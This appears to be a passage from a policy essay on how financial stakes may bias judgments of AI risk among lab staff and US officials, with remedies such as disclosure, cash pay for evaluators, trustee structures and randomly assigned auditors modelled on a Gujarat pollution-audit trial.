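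Some supporters of faster AI development saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would suit the largest companies. Coxon said he made the decision alone and then asked friends and people working on AI safety for advice. Some of them belonged to organisations that had warned about AI for years, and they helped spread his message. Such publicity can benefit someone who resigns, so giving up shares doesn't prove that he had no personal motive. But he could have had much the same publicity in November and kept his first Anthropic shares.

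His history fits self-selection because he left when he could no longer accept the risks. His trust that governments would step in may have been an induced belief, since it allowed him to keep working at OpenAI for more than two years. But he may have held that belief before he took the job, and only his own recollection connects it with his decision to stay. In his thread, he also accused many executives and senior researchers of making strategic statements, choosing careful words for the press to sound reasonable while voicing their fears in private.

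### What departures do to the people who remain

The departures of Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will give up or risk large sums because they think AI is too dangerous. But people who talk themselves into optimism don't resign and announce it, so the public hears much more about people who weren't swayed by money. Two departures reveal very little about the thousands of people who stayed, many of whom signed July's open letter on pacing AI.

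When worried staff leave, the remaining workforce also becomes more optimistic on average, as in the selection model described earlier. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent and 800 put it at 5 per cent. Their average is 12 per cent. If 50 of the worried people leave, the average falls to about 10.5 per cent without anyone changing their mind. If the company then doubles by hiring 950 people whose average is 6 per cent, the overall average falls further, to about 8.3 per cent. At a fast-growing company, hiring can therefore lower the average more than departures do.

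The people who leave may also have been the most willing to object in meetings. Once they are gone, a doubtful colleague has fewer allies, and based on Bénabou's model, denial probably becomes more tempting for her.

A public resignation can have the opposite effect if it persuades colleagues or encourages them to speak. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he took note when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, although he stayed for about two more years. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon within a day of his resignation. In the example, a departure that led the 950 remaining staff to raise their estimates by an average of 2 percentage points would more than offset the loss of the 50 worried people.

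People who leave AI companies often go to work for organisations that check those companies. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Such moves lower the average level of worry inside the companies and may raise it among independent experts. Someone who compared the two groups afterwards would find a wider gap and could wrongly conclude that money had changed people's views.

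## Governments whose economies depend on AI investment

Governments, like AI staff and investors, can lose if AI development slows, because they can come to rely on AI for economic growth, household wealth and tax receipts. Their officials may then be reluctant to conclude that the technology is too dangerous, even if they own no AI shares. The clearest case is the United States, which has most of the leading frontier AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the country also has about half of the world's data-centre capacity.

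### AI's share of American growth

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to American growth range from almost nothing to almost all of it. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of GDP growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs later put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gave 0.4 percentage points.

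Much of the disagreement is about imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, three economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made this adjustment for spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they estimated that the spending added 0.75 percentage points to the annual growth rate in the last quarter of 2025, but that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. The economy grew at a rate of only 0.5 per cent that quarter, so AI's share of growth was 150 per cent before the adjustment and 28 per cent after it.

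The answer also depends on what counts as AI, because the national accounts have no line for it. Knightley, of the Dutch bank ING, tried several definitions for the year to mid-2026 in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* AI's share of growth was 50 per cent when he counted all information-processing equipment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. It fell to 44 per cent when he counted only computers and software, and to 36 per cent when he also subtracted net imports. He settled on about a third. Spending by technology companies is an equally rough guide. Soto and colleagues noted that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

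| Period | Share of growth before subtracting imports | Share after subtracting imports | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 150% | 28% | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% | Soto and colleagues |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% | Knightley |

These shares don't measure how much smaller the economy would be without AI, because some of the workers and money would have gone to other projects. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this with the Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP spent on domestic production. In the model, the extra demand also raised interest rates and discouraged other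 investment, such as housing. GDP ended up about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been, or 0.6 per cent if he included the effects of the boom in share prices. Spread over more than two years, either figure is less than 0.3 points of growth a year.

US growth reached 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest for three years, but estimates of AI's effect on growth still conflicted. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reported an estimate that imports of AI equipment had reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

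### Household wealth and tax receipts

AI also supports the economy by making shareholders richer. Knightley calculated that American households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He assumed that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which gives about $144 billion of extra spending a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. AI caused only part of the rise, but Furman found that seven companies in the AI build-out accounted for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies. The gains go mostly to the rich, since the top fifth of households by income hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth.

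Governments tax some of these gains. California taxes profits on shares at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 per cent. Anthropic's staff held options with a gain of about $142 billion at the company's offer price. If every holder lived in California, exercised the options at that price and paid the top rate, the state would collect about $19 billion. The real sum will be smaller, because some staff live elsewhere and others will give shares away, and it will be spread over years. But California's main budget is a little over $200 billion a year, so even half of the $19 billion would matter. If a pause in AI development halved the share price, it would roughly halve the taxable gain. SpaceX's listing in June created more gains for California to tax, since the company has long employed thousands of people near Los Angeles.

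Several official bodies have warned about this dependence. The IMF (2026) published an article in its magazine saying American GDP would have been "markedly weaker" without AI, and asking whether the boom was a short-lived bubble or a lasting rise in productivity. In October 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee said that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy pointed out that AI equipment needs replacing quickly and that demand for AI is uncertain, so the boom could create economic risks over the next few years.

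These warnings were also unwelcome to governments, yet officials published them. Central banks are freer than ministers to publish such warnings, and watching for bubbles is part of their job. However, the warnings concerned AI share prices and debts, not AI systems escaping human control.

### Why officials without shares have a stake

Voters judge officials partly on growth, share prices and public services. Furman estimated that if AI spending stopped and the share gains disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. A president who caused that by restricting AI would have to defend it at the next election. If the restriction prevented a catastrophe, voters would not see it, and many would conclude that the danger had never been real.

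A president who publicly called AI too dangerous to continue could cause a crash, while one engineer's warning barely moves the value of her shares. The president therefore has a stronger reason than the engineer to keep quiet, and perhaps to believe that there is nothing to warn about.

Officials' optimism can have the same causes as that of company staff. A minister may make a strategic statement to calm markets, or talk herself into the view that suits her budget. Self-selection works differently in government, because a leader who wants rapid AI development can appoint advisers who already agree. Officials who don't study AI also depend on companies for information about the newest systems.

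David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, openly gave a political reason of this kind. In May 2026 he wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is" (Fortune, 2026).

### Official forecasts and wishful thinking

Outside AI, economists have measured optimism in official economic forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found that governments' forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, particularly in booms and at three-year horizons. *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* (de Rugy) charted the average errors for budget balances, which were 0.2 per cent of GDP at one year, 0.8 per cent at two years and 1.5 per cent at three. In the American economy, at about $31 trillion, an error of 1.5 per cent would be about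 $465 billion.

Frankel argued that this optimism helps cause deficits, because a government that expects a boom to last sees no need to save. A later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that rules limiting deficits made the bias worse. Every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the limit of 3 per cent of GDP forecast that they would soon be below it. Because the rule rewarded such forecasts, some were probably strategic, but forecast errors alone can't show what the forecasters believed.

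The results have other limits. Most of the data cover 1999 to 2011, which includes a severe financial crisis that few private forecasters predicted either. A budget forecast can also be wrong because politicians later spend more than they planned. The bias isn't universal. Starting in 2000, Chile had independent experts estimate long-run trends, and its forecasts were not too optimistic afterwards, even in booms.

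Frankel's findings still suggest that officials' views on AI deserve particular caution now, because the United States is in a boom and the worst dangers from AI may be years away. A finance ministry also learns every year how wrong its last forecast was, but nobody can correct an estimate of AI catastrophe that way. The size of a budget error does not, however, show how far an official might underestimate that risk.

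### Personal holdings and waivers

Some officials also have a separate conflict of interest because they have a private stake. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. The White House granted Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, saying that he was selling most of the relevant assets and that the rest were too small to affect his work.

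In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings classed most of those 449 as hardware or software companies, so the definition of AI affected his ethics clearance as well as the growth figures. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. The public filings did not give the value of the investments he had kept.

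The law does not apply to presidents, so Trump needed no waiver to buy the bonds from Meta and the chip makers Broadcom and Qualcomm that he disclosed in late 2025. A bond pays a fixed sum, so its owner gains much less from an AI boom than a shareholder does.

While in office, Sacks had both a private stake and an official one, so his statements from that time can't show which influenced him more, or whether either did. He made stronger claims about the economy's dependence on AI after he left the post. This is only weak evidence that his job was not the main influence, because he remained an outside adviser, and Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* described him as a member of the president's science council.

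### Sacks on recession

On 24 November 2025 David Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) reported that he based this on a Wall Street Journal figure that put AI investment at nearly half of GDP. The figure must have referred to GDP growth, since all investment in computing and software was only about 4 per cent of the economy. On 25 November Sacks denied that he was proposing a bailout.

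Private forecasters were making similar claims at the time, and Sacks may simply have believed them. Fortune (2025) quoted a Deutsche Bank note that called AI investment critical to growth and said the country would otherwise be close to recession.

Later estimates make a recession look less likely. Furman's simulated bust produced "nothing resembling a recession". Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, calculated that a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP, which he thought probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. However, Furman's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* noted that technology companies had borrowed huge sums, so defaults could make a real bust worse. Sacks's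 warning of a risk was defensible, but a recession was much less certain than his conclusion implied.

His claims in May 2026 are harder to defend. He wrote that AI had accounted for 75 per cent of growth in the first quarter and that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Soto and colleagues put AI's share of growth that quarter at about 35 per cent after subtracting imports. He also equated progress in AI with building data centres, but a rule against training more capable models could still let companies build data centres to serve customers of existing models.

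Government economists produced some of the lowest estimates of how much the economy depends on AI investment, while the president's advisers quoted some of the highest. The Spokesman-Review reported that Trump and his team took the high figures as proof that regulation must not hinder AI. Critics such as the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used the same figures to argue that the economy was dangerously addicted to AI. So the dependence can also be a reason for caution, if officials fear that it will grow.

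### Trump's vow

On 29 September 2026 Trump vowed to "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, contrasted this with the alarm of executives such as Dario Amodei, who was at lunch with Trump that day. Amodei owns billions of dollars of AI shares and had called for a slower pace. If personal shareholdings were the main cause of optimism, Amodei should have been the more optimistic of the two.

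Trump was stating a policy, though, not estimating the danger. Someone could think AI is very risky and still refuse to slow it down, for instance because they expected China to continue developing it.

The government's treatment of imports may reveal more than the speech. Axios reported that the Trump administration had largely shielded many of the AI industry's inputs from tariffs, one of Trump's best-known policies. Fortune (2026) reported that imports of AI-related products had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for other imports. Officials were evidently willing to weaken a favoured policy to keep the AI build-out going.

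Trump vowed never to stifle AI, but on the same day he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews. The previous week, his government had agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Asked about working with China, he said, "Why would I want to do anything?" Neither agreement limited what companies could build.

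Some US states have regulated the AI industry despite their financial interest in it. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though few governments gain more from those companies' success. Texas competes hard for data centres, but a 2025 law requires the largest new ones to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Voters blame governors for blackouts and high electricity bills, so answering to voters can also make officials cautious. That caution probably applies mainly to harms that arrive before the next election, in which case officials would neglect the risk of a more distant catastrophe.

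### China, conviction and timing

Competition with China is the reason Trump gave most directly. He said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place (Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*). Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had made a similar argument in January 2026, telling an interviewer that a patchwork of state laws could cause America to lose the "AI race". Someone with no interest in growth figures could sincerely hold this view, but it is also convenient for officials who want the boom to continue, much as the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway is convenient for company staff.

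The timing suggests that economic dependence did not create the policy of favouring rapid AI development. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that summer he published a plan to remove obstacles to AI. Furman's 92 per cent figure became widely known only in the autumn. Officials had already chosen the policy out of conviction, rivalry with China or closeness to the industry, and the growth figures gave them another argument for it. Dependence may matter more from now on, because each year of building makes the policy harder to reverse.

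Comparing countries doesn't settle whether dependence on AI investment makes governments lenient. The European Union has far less AI investment than the United States and passed a broad AI law in 2024, which fits that explanation. But critics say strict rules are one reason the EU has so little investment. China regulates chatbots closely despite its large AI industry, though largely to control political content.

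A verifiable agreement with China to slow down together would be a better test of why officials oppose a pause. Those who mainly feared losing the race would have much less reason to object, while those who mainly feared for growth and share prices would object as strongly as before.

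## Arrangements that separate risk judgments from money

Many of the people able to judge how dangerous the newest AI systems are, in companies or in governments, gain if AI development continues. A structural remedy removes that gain or gives the judgment to someone who doesn't stand to gain. Many professions prefer disclosure, a milder remedy that lets people keep a stake as long as they declare it. Researchers have tested both remedies outside AI.

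### Declaring the stake

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which 147 students played estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for about half of these, a note under the suggestion disclosed this to the estimator.

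In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers suggested values for jars of money to people who had to estimate them. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16 when the estimator did not know about the conflict of interest, and $24.16 when a note revealed it. Cain and colleagues gave two likely reasons for the increase. Advisers may feel entitled to push harder once the other person has been warned, and they may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. After a warning, estimators discounted the advice by up to $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

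The advisers could also earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate. Those estimates hardly differed, at $16.79 without the disclosure note and $16.95 with it. Disclosure therefore changed the advisers' advice far more than their beliefs. It also can't correct a sincere bias, because an engineer who has talked herself into optimism can declare her shares and remain just as optimistic.

Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment with conditions more favorable to disclosure. Each of its 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The task was to estimate the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 when they did not disclose it and $255,000 when they did. A later repetition also found that disclosure made the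 advice more biased.

Other experiments found that disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of what their profession expects. It reduced bias when advisers thought those norms put clients first and increased it when they thought the norms put self-interest first. Two further teams found that disclosure helped when advisers had a reputation to protect or clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that lying was unusually easy to spot in those experiments, because advisers knew the true value within narrow limits and anyone who went outside them was plainly lying. A biased doctor, by contrast, can usually defend the advice and often believes it.

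AI risk is closer to the medical case. Nobody can show that an engineer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is outside the possible range, so listeners can't punish her for it. Disclosure should work better for test results that outsiders can repeat.

Declaring a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers $5 or a lottery worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20 per cent chose it. When he added that he would earn a bonus if they did, 42 per cent chose it, although they trusted him less. Many didn't want to insult him or cost him the money. In a similar experiment, compliance fell from 84 to 52 per cent when a third party, rather than the adviser, revealed the conflict. A minister meeting an AI executive might feel this pressure, though someone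 reading an interview with one feels little of it.

In some settings, disclosing a financial interest makes a person seem more credible. Readers found a blogger's review of a property website more persuasive when a note said the website had paid for it, apparently because payment suggested expertise. Saying "I work at a frontier AI company" could have the same effect. Sah also reports that people sometimes decline a financial stake when they know they will have to declare it, which may be the best argument for disclosure.

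### Auditors assigned by lot

The best evidence for separating risk judgments from money comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have to submit a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants with the state's pollution regulator. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples.

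For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to do so. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ). The dirtiest plants cut it most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

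Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that an AI company or regulator need not find unusually honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not tell how much each contributed. They argued that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

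Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported, so the trial mainly corrected deliberate misreporting rather than sincere bias. The engineers could also measure the same chimney again within days, whereas nobody can check a forecast about the next decade of AI that quickly. But a second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, or check whether a company's monitoring covers all its systems.

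### Cash for risk evaluators

Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes paying these evaluators in cash, so that they have no shares to lose by recommending a stop.

The main objection is that equity makes a warning more credible, because the person giving it loses money. According to the post, however, a company should act on the estimate itself, preferably under rules set beforehand, regardless of how much it cost the person who made it. Setting the rules early should also reduce bias, since the mock litigants in Babcock and colleagues' experiment were much less biased if they read the evidence before learning which side they were on.

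In the earlier example of two invented assessors, equity made an assessor's warnings slightly more convincing but much less frequent. Out of 100 unsafe systems, the assessor with equity warned of 30 and the independent assessor warned of 80.

Anthropic could afford to replace equity with cash. One commenter estimated that mid-level staff earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity for 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. For 50 evaluators, the annual cost would be about $28 million. Mowshowitz put the money Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 at $131 billion.

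Recruitment is a harder problem. An evaluator who took cash in March 2025 would have seen a colleague's equivalent shares become about 15 times as valuable by the listing. People who accepted cash anyway would tend to be less convinced that the company would soar, which might make them better evaluators. Cash would not remove loyalty to colleagues or fear of losing the job, and Moore and colleagues' agents were biased even when paid a flat fee. Paying evaluators in cash would also not change the incentives of the founders, who have the most power over a release and the most shares.

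Commenters on the post noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind advertised safety jobs with equity. Carlsmith's account suggests that Anthropic was still offering equity to people like him when he joined. Another commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought huge benefits to the world. This would reward caution better than ordinary shares do, but holders would still get nothing if the company stopped for good.

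### Stepping aside and selling up

Recusal means that someone with a stake takes no part in the decision. American law requires this of federal employees unless they get a waiver. Recusal works best when most of the people who understand the question have no stake. If Hill's estimate is right that 96 per cent of Anthropic's staff held more than $1 million in equity, recusal would leave almost nobody inside the company to judge a model. Government has the same difficulty, as the waivers for David Sacks illustrate, because the person a president wants for his knowledge of an industry often has investments in it.

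Selling their shares lets informed people keep judging risks with less money at stake. But Anthropic releases its shares for sale in stages, so an evaluator who sold as much as she could at the listing and again after the yearly results would still have over half her stake. The company could let evaluators sell sooner, but a faster sale might look like insider trading unless the evaluator had set the dates in advance.

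If she then buys a fund that tracks the American stock market, she will still be heavily exposed to AI, as Carlsmith was through the shares he owned before joining Anthropic. Government bonds would separate her savings from AI more completely.

The strongest objection to having evaluators sell their financial stakes is that the sale may come too late. Chen and Gesche's advisers stayed biased after their bonus had ended, so selling before an evaluator first assesses a system should help more than selling afterwards.

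### Trustees without shares

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving power to people without a financial stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" members who can choose and remove some of the company's directors. The trust owns a single special share that earns nothing, and according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees can't sell it. Under the 2026 prospectus, the directors the trust elects make up a majority of the board.

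The trust's board majority depends partly on the founders. According to Head Topics, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a voting majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the appointment. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. The trust may therefore be unable to outvote the founders' side in a dispute over safety unless the founders have accepted the seventh director.

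NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only by acting through the board.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that they could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) confirmed that a large enough majority of stockholders, which grows over time, could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

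The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, which says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the directors they choose may have one. Chris Liddell, whom the trust put on the board, bought about $5 million of shares at the listing. The Standard named him as one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Investors usually like directors to own shares because it ties them to the company's success, but that tie is a problem if the directors' job is to say when to stop.

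A board with little financial stake in a company can't use its authority for long if the people with shares can take the company's work elsewhere. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, most of whose members held no equity, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave, when many of them expected to sell shares in a tender offer valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Staff also had other reasons to want him back, including loyalty and doubts about the board's explanation.

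### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and Head Topics reported that the company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. The founders' pledge reduces what they can spend on themselves but does less to reduce their conflict of interest.

At the offer price, a founder who gives away the promised 80 per cent keeps about $4 billion, more than a family could easily spend. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the founder about $400 million and the chosen causes about $1.6 billion. A sincere donor who cares more about curing malaria than about personal wealth may find the second loss more painful, and can even feel a duty to keep the price high.

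Matching gifts increase the amount a donor's cause can lose if the shares fall. Anthropic's job adverts have offered to match equity that staff donate. If an employee pledges $10 million of shares and the company matches it one for one, a 10 per cent fall in the share price costs her cause $2 million instead of $1 million.

If a donor gives shares now and the charity sells them at once, neither has any further financial interest in their price. A donor who pledges to give the shares in ten years keeps that interest until then. If AI company staff become large donors to organisations that evaluate AI companies, those organisations will also have a reason to hope that the shares do well.

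### Outside evaluators in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that ordinary outside testing is not enough, because evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release, while the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety organisation, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

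Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from the non-profit METR, which would publish its risk assessments. It also said evaluators should not own equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff had equipment and workspace inside the company, and that Anthropic could require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

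The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic had already named as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, while non-profits would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody doing this work should have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but size is a weak safeguard. Arthur Andersen failed as Enron's auditor even though Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue.

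OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

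Both companies chose their evaluators, set the terms of access and can end the arrangement, since their promises are voluntary. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators. METR is more independent than a Gujarat auditor in one respect, because it doesn't depend on fees from the company it checks, but its position is no more secure. It also faces a risk those auditors didn't, because its staff may spend months working among the people they assess. King's experiment suggests that it would help, at least partly, if evaluators answered to other evaluators and lost standing when they missed something.

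According to CNBC, the White House accord of 29 September encouraged companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but left open who would fund the work, how much access evaluators would get and to whom they would report.

California plans a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois plans to require audits from 2028. Gujarat had the equivalent of both before the trial. Its regulator certified auditors, re-examined them every two years and could strike off those who cheated, and a court had made the audits compulsory. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and 29 per cent of the readings were falsely reported as passing. The effectiveness of the state laws will therefore depend heavily on whether developers can choose and pay a lenient auditor.

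Under an AI version of the Gujarat system, every frontier AI company would pay a fee into a pool, and a regulator would assign evaluators and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Few organisations have the expertise to run these tests, and companies would object to showing their secrets to randomly chosen outsiders. The regulator could partly address this objection by vetting a small group of evaluators first and choosing among them at random.

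### Which remedy treats which cause

If employees sell their shares, the staff still won't include the worried people who never applied. Disclosing financial interests also doesn't correct errors that people sincerely believe. Outside evaluators can correct for self-selection among staff, but they are self-selected too, since people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of testing it. A regulator that assigns evaluators could choose people who started with different views.

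| Remedy | Induced belief | Self-selection | Strategic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No effect on sincere bias | Little, though some people avoid a stake they must declare | Can reduce or increase exaggeration |
| Cash pay for evaluators | Removes the motive of share wealth, leaves loyalty | May attract people less sure the company will soar | Makes a warning cheaper to give |
| Recusal | Keeps a biased judgment out of the decision | No effect if the replacement is a colleague | Little effect on public statements |
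| Selling shares | Weakens the motive, but old judgments may persist | No effect | Makes honesty cheaper |
| Pledging shares for later | Little effect if the donor cares about the cause | No effect | Little effect |
| Trustees without a stake | Protects the trustees, but not directors who own shares | Depends on who picks the trustees | Little effect on staff |
| Evaluators chosen by the company | Weaker than among staff, but may grow with time inside | Adds people who did not join the company | Company may still limit access or remove findings |
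| Evaluators assigned by lot, paid from a pool and rechecked | Removes the need to please the company | Helps if the pool holds varied views | Strong where others can repeat the test |
| Ending bans on criticism by former staff | No effect | No effect | Frees leavers to say what they think |
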